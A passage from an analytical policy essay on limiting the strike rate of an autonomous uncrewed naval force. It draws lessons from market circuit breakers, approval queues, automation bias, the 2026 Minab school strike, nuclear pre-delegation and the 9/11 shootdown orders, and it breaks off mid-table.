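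Gerig and Murphy traced the fall to a surge in trading and a shortage of orders to trade against, not to the bands. But an SEC staff study found that the limits then hindered the recovery. *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports that 60 percent of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. One exchange, NYSE Arca, tightly limited how far a price could move when trading reopened, so a fund that had fallen too far could not return to a sensible price in one step. This may have set off further halts, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

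The bands treated a move back toward normal the same as a move away from it. A military cap could repeat this error by delaying orders to recall a missile, break off an attack or withdraw. Those orders should never need approval or count toward the limit.

The market-wide halt had a different defect that morning because it relied on old data. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, a partial reprint of the SEC study, shows that the published S&P 500 index fell 5.2 percent while the largest fund tracking it fell 7.8 percent. Many stocks had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, and the index was still using their prices from the previous Friday. The halt required a 7 percent fall in the index, so it was never triggered. Similarly, if the strait force's boats report their strikes late, the count may be 2 when the force has already made 5.

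### China's four days with a circuit breaker

On January 4, 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 percent (BOFIT, 2016).

China's stock market circuit breaker closed the market on its first day. After the 15-minute pause, prices fell to the second trigger in seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016), which quotes a trader who described investors rushing for the door. On January 7 the fall after the pause took one minute, DW reported, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that the regulator's spokesman denied that the breaker was the main cause of the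 slump but conceded that "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect".

Economists call a rush toward a known limit the "magnet effect". In 1994, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam theorized that traders who fear that a halt will trap them sell earlier than they otherwise would, which makes the halt more likely. The Chinese episode fits this theory, because selling intensified when the market was only 2 percentage points from a full-day closure. But the market was already falling, and two days of trading aren't enough to distinguish the fear of being locked in from the fear of losing money.

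American experience suggests that the spacing between triggers matters. The first two US triggers are 6 percentage points apart, at 7 and 13 percent. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) examines the four days in March 2020 when the market reached the first trigger. It did not reach the second on any of those days. This doesn't rule out a rush toward the first trigger, but there was no rush from the first to the second like the one in China.

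The magnet effect depends on the fear of being locked out, so it carries over to some military limits better than others. A cap on the strait force alone would not lock its opponent out of anything, so the opponent would have no reason to hurry. A breaker that paused both armies, like the one Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose, would give each side a reason to seize ground before the pause began.

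### Where markets and war differ

The broker's own check is the best model for an action cap, because both are limits a party sets on itself. The details of Rule 15c3-5 are also worth copying, including the chief executive's annual certification. For the strait force, a named senior officer could certify the limits, which would at least make one person responsible for knowing whether they work.

A limit should also count actions that are still under way. The SEC criticized Knight because its position limits left out orders it had sent but not yet completed. The military equivalent is a missile in flight. If two of the strait force's strikes have landed and two more missiles are on their way, the count should be 4, and the next launch should wait. A force that counted only impacts could launch many more missiles before the first of them landed.

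FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reports that examiners also found brokers that left whole types of order out of their checks, and others that relied on a vendor's controls without understanding them. A force that buys its boats from one company and its drones from another could easily make both mistakes.

Price bands and market-wide halts are much harder to adapt to war because, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law noted, war has no central exchange to impose them. Two opposing armies also have no shared number like the price, which everyone on an exchange accepts. Even in markets that number can be wrong, as the official index was for about 12 minutes on August 24, 2015.

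A trading halt in a stock also binds all traders equally. No competitor can use the five minutes to gain an advantage, so each trader loses relatively little by waiting. But when the strait force reaches its cap, the other navy can keep moving. This difference is the strongest reason not to treat the success of market pauses as evidence that military pauses are safe.

Markets can also undo some of their mistakes. After the flash crash, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Even when a mistaken trade stands, the firm can usually recover most of the money by reversing it. Citigroup lost about 3 percent of the value it sold by accident, and Knight lost about 7 percent of the positions it built. A mistaken missile strike does its full damage on impact. That is why Citigroup's New York desk could tolerate a limit of $4 billion, far above its normal business,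 while a limit of 4 strikes may be too high if the first one hits a nuclear command post. The escalation thresholds have to handle that case because a rate limit can't.

After a market accident, a regulator can obtain every firm's records and publish a second-by-second account of what happened. Two governments that clash at sea each have their own logs and little reason to share them, so a state that stopped at its cap may have no way to prove it.

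The financial record also overrepresents failures, because regulators investigate them and rarely write up an order that a broker's limit blocked. Nobody can tell from these cases how often such limits prevent a serious mistake. In the clearest success among them, Citigroup's hard limits stopped $248 billion of unintended sales, and the public knows about it only because the other controls let some of the basket through.

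## Setting the number, the time window and the approver

One programmer could read the strait force's limit of 4 cross-border strikes in 6 hours as 4 missiles, and another as 4 salvos of ten missiles. Depending on how the software measures the six hours, the force might be able to make 8 strikes in five minutes. The drafter has to specify what to count, for which craft, over what period, when the count resets, and who can approve more strikes once the limit is reached.

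### What counts as one

Suppose the force fires six missiles at a convoy of eight trucks across the border. Four missiles each destroy a truck, one sets fire to a fuel depot beside the road, and one misses. The software could record 6 launches, 8 targets, 1 engagement or 5 things destroyed.

Launches are the easiest to count because each one occurs in the force's own hardware, before any damage. But a launch count treats a small drone and a half-ton warhead as equal, and a force that fires two missiles at one launcher to be sure of hitting it uses up half its allowance.

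A target count depends on sensors, which may register eight trucks as seven or twelve. Counting engagements matches the wording of the UN draft, but it requires a rule for grouping shots, such as "all weapons fired within two minutes at objects within 200 meters". Under that rule, forty missiles fired at one corner of an airfield could count as a single engagement.

Effects matter most to the neighbor, but the force learns of them too late to hold a launch. They can also be far out of proportion to any other count. The Associated Press (2026) reports that at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab on February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people but would have counted as one target.

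Launches are therefore the best unit for the limit, and effects are better for reviewing it afterwards. For the strait force, each weapon sent across the border should count as one strike from the moment of launch. Whatever the unit, planning software may produce plans that do more damage per count.

### Weights for graver acts

A drafter can make up for some of the crudeness of a launch count by charging more for graver acts. The software gives each proposed strike a weight *w* and holds it for approval if

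*w* + *S* > 4,

where *S* is the total weight of the strikes in the last six hours. If a small drone costs 1 and a large missile costs 2, a force that has used one of each has spent 3. It may send another drone, but a second missile has to wait.

Any act that weighs more than 4 needs approval, even if it is the first of the day. A weight above the limit therefore works as an escalation threshold, so one formula can cover both kinds of cap. A strike on a new target class, for example, might have a weight of 5. If the approver allows the strike and it stays in the total, the force can make no cross-border strike without approval for the next six hours, which seems sensible after so serious an act.

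Weights equate different acts at rates that nobody has measured. The example above treats two missiles as equal to four drones, and a neighbor may not agree. It is also easy to set a weight slightly too low. If a leadership bunker has a weight of 4, the force could hit one every six hours without asking. A drafter should use only a few whole-number weights, and keep those of 4 or less for acts the government is willing to let the force carry out alone.

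### Whose strikes count

The limit covers all 60 craft together, but the neighbor sees strikes by one country and may not care which command launched them. If a second force with its own cap of 4 operates farther up the coast, the neighbor could receive 8. If piloted jets have already hit six targets that morning, the situation is tense before the machines fire. The cautious choice is to include piloted strikes in the count, so that after a morning like that the machines need approval for every strike.

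A shared count works only while the craft can communicate. The drafter could instead split the allowance, giving 1 strike to each of four groups of 15 craft. The total is still 4, but a group that finds two good targets can strike only one of them, even if the other groups have found none.

### Three ways to measure six hours

The simplest method uses fixed windows, such as midnight to 6:00 and 6:00 to noon, with a new allowance at the start of each. The force could make 4 strikes at 5:58 and 4 more at 6:01.

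A sliding window has no such boundary. Before each launch, the software counts the launches in the previous six hours and holds the strike if there have already been four. It only has to store the times of recent launches.

Network engineers often control data traffic with a different method, the token bucket. Applied to the strait, the force would hold a stock of permissions, spend one on each strike, and gain new ones at a steady rate *r* until it had a maximum of *b*. Starting from a full bucket, the most it can do in a time *T* is

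*b* + *rT*.

To limit a force to 4 strikes in any six hours, a drafter must keep *b* + *rT*, the bucket size plus the permissions gained during the window, at or below 4. A bucket of 2 that gains one permission every 180 minutes meets that condition. A bucket of 4 that gains one every 90 minutes has the right long-run average but allows 8 strikes in six hours, because the force can use the 4 permissions it has stored and then the 4 that arrive during the window.

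| Method | Most within a few minutes | Most in any 6 hours | Most in any 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed windows, 4 in each | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| Sliding window, 4 in any 6 hours | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Bucket of 4, one more every 90 minutes | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Bucket of 2, one more every 180 minutes | 2 | 4 | 10 |

The small bucket spreads the strikes out but halves the long-run rate. The sliding window is better if the force may need all 4 strikes at once, and it is the method that matches the words "in any 6 hours". However, it would still let the force make 16 strikes a day, every day, without approval. A second sliding window of perhaps 8 strikes in any 24 hours would halve that total.

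The window also has to be longer than the time people need to notice a mistake. Without a cap, the faulty force that strikes every two minutes makes 15 strikes in the half hour its commanders need to understand what is happening. A limit of 4 strikes in any ten minutes only reduces that to 12, because the allowance keeps renewing.

### When the allowance comes back

With any of these methods, the allowance renews simply because time has passed. That is enough if people will have found any mistake by then, but the Minab strike suggests they may not. An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had hit the school site. News of a preliminary finding of American responsibility did not come out until March 11, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). By then, 44 six-hour windows would have passed, each with a new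 allowance for software using the same database.

The alternative is for a person to restore the allowance after checking what the last strikes hit. One reason to prefer this comes from Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm. He thinks that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The drawback is that the force's allowance stays at zero if the reviewer is busy or the smoke hasn't cleared.

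A reasonable compromise is to require both, so that the strait force would regain its 4 strikes only after six hours had passed and an officer had signed an assessment of the earlier ones. Strikes that the approver has allowed should also stay in the count, so that the machines don't begin the evening with a full allowance after the approver has permitted ten strikes that afternoon.

Each approval should also cover only a named target and expire at a set time, because a target that was worth the risk when the approval was given may not be a few hours later.

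### A cap moves work to people

The approver has to answer a request for every proposed strike above the cap. If the strait force proposes 40 cross-border strikes in its first six hours, it carries out 4 without approval and sends 36 to the approver, an average of 6 an hour. If it proposes 70, it sends 66, or 11 an hour.

Suppose one approver takes an average of 5 minutes per case and so can decide 12 an hour. The standard formula for a single queue gives the mean time from request to decision, in hours, as

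1 / (12 − λ),

where λ is the number of requests per hour.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the approver is busy | Mean time to a decision | Chance of more than 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 61% |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit | |

Going from 6 requests an hour to 11 nearly doubles the work but makes the delay six times as long, because an approver near full capacity has almost no spare time to catch up after a few slow cases. For harder cases that take 15 minutes each, only 3 requests an hour produce the 60-minute delay.

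The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, and that decision times vary randomly, with many short ones and a few long ones. It also assumes that the approver takes cases in order without a break, that no request lapses, and that the queue has run long enough to settle. The figure for 11 an hour is therefore too pessimistic for a short clash, because a queue that starts empty needs more than a day to build up to that average.

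The assumption that requests arrive independently errs in the other direction. It understates delays because fighting comes in bursts, so a drafter should plan for the worst half hour rather than the average day. Twenty requests spread randomly over six hours would take about 7 minutes each, but if they all arrive together, the average is more than 52 minutes and the last one takes 100.

With 70 proposals, raising the cap from 4 to 10 would cut the requests to 10 an hour and the mean delay to 30 minutes, but it would also allow six more strikes that nobody has checked. Adding a second approver works better, because two people sharing one queue of 11 requests an hour would answer in a little over 6 minutes on average. But each would see only half of the requests and might miss a pattern that one person would notice, so they would need to keep a shared log and read it regularly.

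The approver can also shorten the delay by deciding faster, which needs nobody's permission. If a single approver spends 4 minutes on each case instead of 5, the mean delay at 11 requests an hour falls from 60 minutes to 15. An officer whose commander is complaining about the delay will probably shorten each review by that minute.

The choice of approver also affects the delay. A defense minister who can spare one hour in six for the strait can decide 12 cases in that time. Ordinary requests for a fifth or sixth strike should therefore go to a duty officer with no stake in the mission, and only the most serious, such as a request to attack a foreign warship, should go to the minister. The rule could also cap the approver at 6 decisions an hour and send further requests to a second officer. That would guard against the haste reported in the use of Lavender.

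### What hurry does to approval

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's advice instead of checking for oneself. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people perform a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and correct readings from other instruments.

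A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent it. Much of this research comes from simulators, so a drafter can't use it to estimate how often a military approver would wrongly accept a strike. But it suggests that telling the approver to be careful will not be enough.

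People can make such mistakes without a computer. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes authorizing fire as a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. The information from radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all agreed, which made the mistake more convincing, but the platoon fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. After a US Navy ship shot down one of the Navy's own jets, a command investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed (Seck, 2025, *Five minutes of chaos*).

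The usual phrase for human approval, "human in the loop," doesn't address any of this. In *The End of the Loop*, the Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that the phrase is meaningless as a standard because it sets no minimum quality for the human's part in the decision. A cap that requires only that a human approve has the same gap. Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

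### The 2026 strikes on Iran

The American campaign against Iran is a recent large-scale test of fast human approval. The Pentagon says that commanders, not software, decided on the strikes. The campaign is therefore useful evidence about the approval that a cap relies on, though weak evidence about what machines do alone.

O'Connor reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from the Maven software, and 13,000 within a month. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites The Washington Post for the first-day figure and for the view that AI partly made it possible. The first-day figure works out to about 42 targets an hour. If final approval took 5 minutes per target, that step alone would take 83 hours, or four people working almost without a pause for the whole day.

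This doesn't prove that anyone had only seconds to decide, because staff can check a planned target well before the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes human reviewers looking over targets in the 24 to 48 hours beforehand. The strait force's requests would be harder to check in advance, since many would concern targets its sensors had only just found.

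American responsibility for the school strike is close to settled, though not officially. Two officials told The Intercept that the military had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the region, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The Pentagon had still not released its investigation by late November. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to at least 175.

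The causes are less certain, because the accounts come mostly from unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry. The accounts agree that outdated intelligence played a part. According to Just Security, the school shares a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. American databases still listed the site as military. In a CNN account carried by Egypt Independent, an official described failures that went back years and involved several layers.

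People disagree more about whether haste and trust in software contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the review. By this account, Maven helped staff cut vetting from hours to minutes, and some of them expected it to flag outdated intelligence, which it did not. Erfan's newsletter is a second-hand source and openly hostile to the Trump administration. If the account is right, the staff made the same error as the people in the flying experiment, who missed what the computer did not point out. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

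The sources who spoke to Semafor blamed people instead. Reviewers who did not compare new satellite photographs with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Both explanations can be true, since people had let the data go stale and had also decided how much to rely on the software.

Reduced staffing may also have contributed to civilian deaths in Iran. The Pentagon's center for protecting civilians went from 40 people to nine during 2025, The Intercept (2026) reports. But current and former staff of the civilian-protection program told ProPublica that it is impossible to know whether a stronger team would have helped the military avoid them.

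The most serious allegations are legal. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which fits the officials' account that planners mistook it for part of a base. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, which are not legally binding.

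A cap like the strait force's would probably not have prevented the strike on the school, because it would only have sent the strike to a person for approval, and people were already approving the strikes. Even an approver with plenty of time would have had little reason to refuse if the only file on the screen listed the site as a naval base. An approver needs evidence from outside the database behind the software's recommendation, and even a crude second source might help. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts suggest automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a human reviewer.

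Since February, American commanders have added open-source information to the targeting process and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now flag inconsistencies, but it still cannot correct the underlying databases. For the strait force, the rule could require every request to show the date of its newest image, and block any request whose image is more than 90 days old, the age limit the Joint Chiefs generally preferred for casualty estimates. A new image would have been useful at Minab, where, by Erfan's account, a satellite photograph from 2018 already showed a soccer pitch and playground markings at the school.

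### What could justify a particular number

No published field data show that a limit of 4 strikes in 6 hours is safer than a limit of 3 or 10. There are ways to argue for a number, but they start from different assumptions and may lead to different limits.

A drafter could set the limit from the chance of error. Suppose a government will accept at most a 5 percent chance that the force makes at least one wrong strike in any six hours. If each strike has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, the limit is 5 strikes, because 1 − 0.99⁵ is 4.9 percent. At an error rate of 2 percent the limit falls to 2, and at half a percent it rises to 10. The limit depends almost entirely on the error rate, which nobody has published for such a force in combat. The calculation is also of little use if the errors come from one shared flaw, because all the strikes may then be wrong together.

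A government may do better to assume that every strike within the allowance is a mistake, and ask how many it could explain to the neighbor without starting a war. A minister's answer is probably more useful than a calculation based on an invented error rate, though it is still a guess about how another government would react.

The limit can also be based on past activity. If the force has never needed more than two cross-border strikes in six hours during exercises and patrols, a fifth is a sign that something unusual is happening and that a person should look. This method needs no theory of escalation, but it works only if activity in quiet months is a useful guide to activity in a crisis. Military need sets a minimum for the limit. If the approver takes 10 minutes to answer and the force can expect to find two missile launchers about to fire in that time, an allowance of one strike is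 too low.

The approver's capacity can require a much higher number. If the force proposes 70 strikes in six hours, the allowance would have to be 34 to keep requests down to 6 an hour. A government that could explain away no more than 4 mistakes can't accept that. Changing the cap won't resolve the conflict, so the government has to hire more approvers, let requests wait, or make the force propose fewer strikes.

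The figure of 4 for the strait force is therefore provisional. Whoever signs the rule should record which argument was used to set the figure, so that a later commander can tell whether a change, such as doubling the fleet to 120 craft, is a reason to revise it.

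## Deciding what happens when no approver can be reached

Suppose the strait force makes its fourth cross-border strike at 2:00 one morning, and at 2:05 jamming cuts every link to the approver. Ten minutes later a drone finds a missile launcher on the far shore. Striking it requires approval, which nobody can give. The force will follow whatever default the drafter wrote, which could be to hold, withdraw, continue at a lower limit, or use authority delegated in advance. A drone with no antenna, like those over Zaporizhzhia, can never reach an approver, so it always follows the default.

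### Four defaults and what they cost

The table compares the defaults over a 12-hour blackout that starts when the force has just used up its allowance. The figures for the last two defaults are examples.

| Default | Most cross-border strikes without approval | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold: keep patrolling, but make no strike that needs approval | 0 | Targets across the border escape, or fire |
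| Withdraw: return to where contact is likely | 0 | Nobody guards the strait |
| Lower limit: 1 strike after each 6 hours of silence | 2 | Nobody checks the strikes, and the force's information gets older |
| Delegated authority: 4 strikes on listed launchers | 4 | A broken link loosens the cap |

A drafter who requires an officer's signature to renew the allowance, and writes no other rule for a blackout, has in effect chosen to hold, because the signature can't arrive. If the allowance renewed automatically over time, the force could make 8 strikes during the 12-hour blackout.

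An opponent who knows that the force holds or withdraws when no approver can be reached can trigger that response by jamming communications. Withdrawal helps the opponent more, because it clears the strait without a shot. If the jamming also blocks satellite navigation, withdrawing is risky because a boat that has lost its position may cross the border on the way home.

Delegated authority removes the reward for jamming and may deter it. But the force can't tell who or what cut the link, so a storm, a failed antenna or a third country that wants a war could trigger strikes that the approver might have refused.

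The fear of losing weapons is a poor reason to let a force fire when it cannot reach an approver. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995) that Soviet rocket troops planned to blow up their own missiles and silos if a conventional attack was about to overrun them. An uncrewed boat about to be captured could likewise disable its missiles instead of firing them.

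### Eisenhower's instructions

Pre-delegation gives a subordinate authority in advance, to be used if stated conditions arise. Unlike the ordinary tiers of engagement authority, it has no effect until then. In the best-documented case, U.S. President Eisenhower allowed the use of nuclear weapons in air defense in April 1956 and approved a broader authorization in May 1957. Officials then took until late 1959 to finish the instructions that put the broader authorization into effect.

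The conditions were strict on paper. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allowed the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, to act only when urgency "clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. The authority lasted only until he could communicate with one of them. Before retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States, he needed confirmation, through procedures the president had approved, that it had happened. He also had to make sure nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation."

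Other limits concerned the size of the attack and of the response. A February 1957 draft, summarized by Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks or in defense of minor forces. It limited commanders to the number and size of weapons they needed and required them to report to the president at once.

Eisenhower didn't want senior commanders to pass this power down without his specific approval, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, as the National Security Archive found in the record of a December 1958 meeting. He expected only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, according to Burr (2001), *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. He also sent a senior Pentagon official to meet them so that they would be of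 "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the text.

In 1958 James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, reviewed a draft and found gaps in its wording. Lay pointed out in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that the draft defined an attack as a major assault that threatened the country's security, but then gave the example of one submarine trying to slip into a major port. It let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker belonged to the Soviet bloc, although a Middle Eastern country might own the submarine. It also let them defend themselves against every part of the attacking force, including parts inside Soviet territory, and with long-range weapons, whose use would be hard to distinguish from retaliation.

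By 1964 the delegation covered four cases, which the national security adviser set out for President Johnson in *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (Bundy, 1964). The first two were air defense and action against an imminent missile attack from the sea. In these cases, commanders could act without contacting the president if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack, but they could hit only military targets in the air or at sea. The other two cases were retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States and a response to a major assault on American forces abroad or at sea. Commanders had to make "every effort" to reach the president in both, but in the second only as far as was consistent with preserving their command. In response to an assault on forces abroad, they could strike the attackers but not the Soviet Union.

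Eisenhower thought a nuclear explosion that hit only military forces was much less serious, and he gave commanders more freedom in such cases than over cities. This principle is worth copying, and the strait force could do so by keeping some freedom to act over open water during a blackout and none beyond the border.

### What the delegation bought, and what went unnoticed

The instructions let commanders defend the country when calling Washington would take too long, and retaliate if the president was dead. They also set limits on what commanders could do, so a general who lost contact would not have to improvise. Their value as a deterrent is more doubtful, because the government kept them so secret that their existence became public only in the early 1980s. An enemy can't be deterred by a delegation it doesn't know about, though Soviet planners may have guessed that one existed.

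Secrecy also made mistakes harder to find. In October 1968, Johnson's advisers told him that if he died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, the standing instructions called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and no matter which country was responsible. Bundy's summary four years earlier had not mentioned China. Johnson approved a narrower version that allowed a limited response against the country responsible and a conventional answer to a conventional attack. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes a meeting record in which his adviser Walt Rostow said of the old plan, "This was dangerous." Even officials who wrote top-secret studies of how communications might fail had not been free to discuss the instructions. The public record does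 not show whether any such delegation exists today.

A drafter should not copy the instruction in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. It required the commander to try every available means of communication to find out whether an attack had occurred. He could assume that the United States was under attack only after establishing that communications were impossible.

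How strongly a loss of contact suggests an attack depends on how often it happens for harmless reasons. Suppose weather, faults and minor jamming cut off the strait force for more than ten minutes 50 times a year, while an attack on its headquarters happens once in 20 years. There would be about 1,000 harmless losses of contact for each attack, so software that treated every loss as a sign of war would almost always be wrong.

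Trying every link helps less than it seems, because links often share a weak point. If three links were each down for one hour in 100, independently, all three would be down together for only one hour in a million, or about one hour in 114 years. But Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) describes how Strategic Air Command lost touch in November 1961 with both the early-warning radar in Greenland and the headquarters of the continent's air defense. Both lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. A bomber crew near the radar confirmed that the radar was still standing. A jammer near the strait could likewise cut off several links at once.

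### Perimeter: what is documented and what is reported

The Soviet Union went further, though how far is disputed. Hoffman writes in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* that Soviet leaders feared "decapitation", an American strike that would kill them within minutes. Korobushin said a decision took only 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site. But radar could not confirm an incoming attack until about 14 minutes before the first impact, so the leaders might be dead before they decided anything.

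The Soviet answer to this problem was Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. Command rockets launched from hardened silos would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the remaining missiles. Pentagon contractors' interviews with former Soviet officials are good evidence that these rockets existed, and in 2011 the head of Russia's rocket forces said publicly that Perimeter was still in service.

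Whether a machine could launch them by itself is much less certain. In December 1992 Korobushin described sensors for light, radioactivity and pressure that would set off the system without anyone pressing a button. He said it was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told the same interviewer that his team had designed the automatic trigger but that the chief of the General Staff had rejected it, apparently on Korobushin's advice. Hines and colleagues include both accounts, written up from notes. A third officer, Andrian Danilevich, recalled that the Soviets had judged such systems "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. Yet Burr and Savranskaya (2009) note in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that several of those interviewed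 maintained that the trigger was deployed.

Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* gives a version between these accounts. In it, the system that entered service in 1985 required three things before anyone could fire the command rockets: leaders had to switch it on in a crisis, contact with them had to fail, and sensors had to detect nuclear explosions. A few duty officers in a deep bunker would then decide whether to fire. If this is right, even in a system built for nuclear war, losing contact with leaders was not enough to trigger a launch, and the final decision still belonged to people.

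Nicholas Thompson reported in Wired in 2009 that Perimeter was also meant to restrain Soviet leaders, since a leader who was sure of retaliation could wait when a warning might be false. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of that article, takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a secret doomsday machine deters nobody. A system kept secret from the enemy can still restrain its own side, even though it can't deter the enemy. The argument for restraint doesn't apply well to the strait. Commanders there might also be calmer if they knew the force would keep fighting without them, but in a blackout they would mostly lose the chance to strike some targets, which they can strike another day.

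### Shooting down an airliner

Delegation has been fully tested several times in air defense but never in nuclear forces. In the air defense cases, the problem was often that people didn't know what an order meant or what they were looking at.

The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* reports that the northeastern air-defense sector had two alert sites on September 11, 2001, with two fighters each. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute*, when the sector's commander, Colonel Robert Marr, asked for instructions about the first hijacking, General Larry Arnold told him to get the jets moving and "get authorities later." That was a sensible use of initiative because the fighters could still be called back after takeoff.

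The decision to fire took much longer. According to the commission's final account, Vice President Dick Cheney authorized it between 10:10 and 10:15, and the authorization reached the sector at 10:31. The last hijacked plane had crashed at 10:03. If its passengers had not fought back, it would have reached Washington by 10:23 at the latest.

Even then the sector did not pass the order on. Leaders in Washington believed the fighters overhead were allowed to shoot, but the pilots had been told only to "ID type and tail," according to American RadioWorks' *The Hijackings*. Military officials said that the pilots had no specific target and that nobody could tell them to shoot down just any airliner. The commission's executive director, Philip Zelikow, told RFE/RL that the sector's commander had not understood what the order implied.

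Meanwhile, other fighters took off from Andrews Air Force Base at the Secret Service's request, outside the normal chain of command. The commission found that their pilots were flying "weapons free", meaning the lead pilot could decide whether to shoot. So two groups of armed jets were over the same city under opposite rules, and neither the president nor the vice president knew about the second group. At about 10:30 Cheney had also authorized an attack on what was suspected to be a hijacked plane a few miles out but turned out to be a medical helicopter.

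Within weeks the government delegated the decision. The New York Times reported on September 27 that two Air Force generals, one responsible for the continental United States and the other for Alaska, could order a threatening airliner destroyed if there was no time to reach the president, the defense secretary or the head of North American air defense. The change shortened the chain of approval but still required a general's decision, and it did not make a hijacking easier to recognize.

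Germany passed a law in 2005 that let the defense minister order such a shootdown, and its Federal Constitutional Court struck down the provision on February 15, 2006. The court held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere objects and violate their dignity and right to life. It also doubted that officials would know enough in the time available, since reports from the cockpit might be wrong or out of date. It found no such violation if the aircraft was uncrewed or carried only the attackers, and it did not address attacks meant to destroy the state.

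In 2013 the court ruled on a related clause that let the minister act alone in urgent cases when the armed forces helped in a disaster. It held that the cabinet as a whole must decide, even in an emergency, and accepted that the cabinet might sometimes fail to decide in time. Together the rulings show why a drafter should check, before writing any delegation, whether anyone may lawfully authorize the act and whether that person may hand the power to someone else.

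The closest and worst precedent for the strait force is the downing of Ukraine International Airlines flight 752. On January 8, 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an air-defense unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down the airliner minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his command and had ten seconds to decide.

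Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had moved the launcher without realigning it, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees and a plane climbing away from Tehran appeared to be approaching the city. The authority also said that an operator who couldn't reach the coordination center was not permitted to fire. A Canadian government team found in 2021 that Iran had not supported its account with evidence, so there is only Iran's word that the call failed. If the account is true, Iran had the right default, but the operator didn't follow it.

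### Which conditions a machine can check

These cases suggest that a delegation needs at least five conditions. The third column shows how a government might write them if it wanted the strait force to strike during a blackout.

| Condition | American nuclear instructions | Possible rule for the strait force | What software can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No time or means to get the president's decision | No signed message on any link for 10 minutes, and a launcher has fired | The silence, but not its cause |
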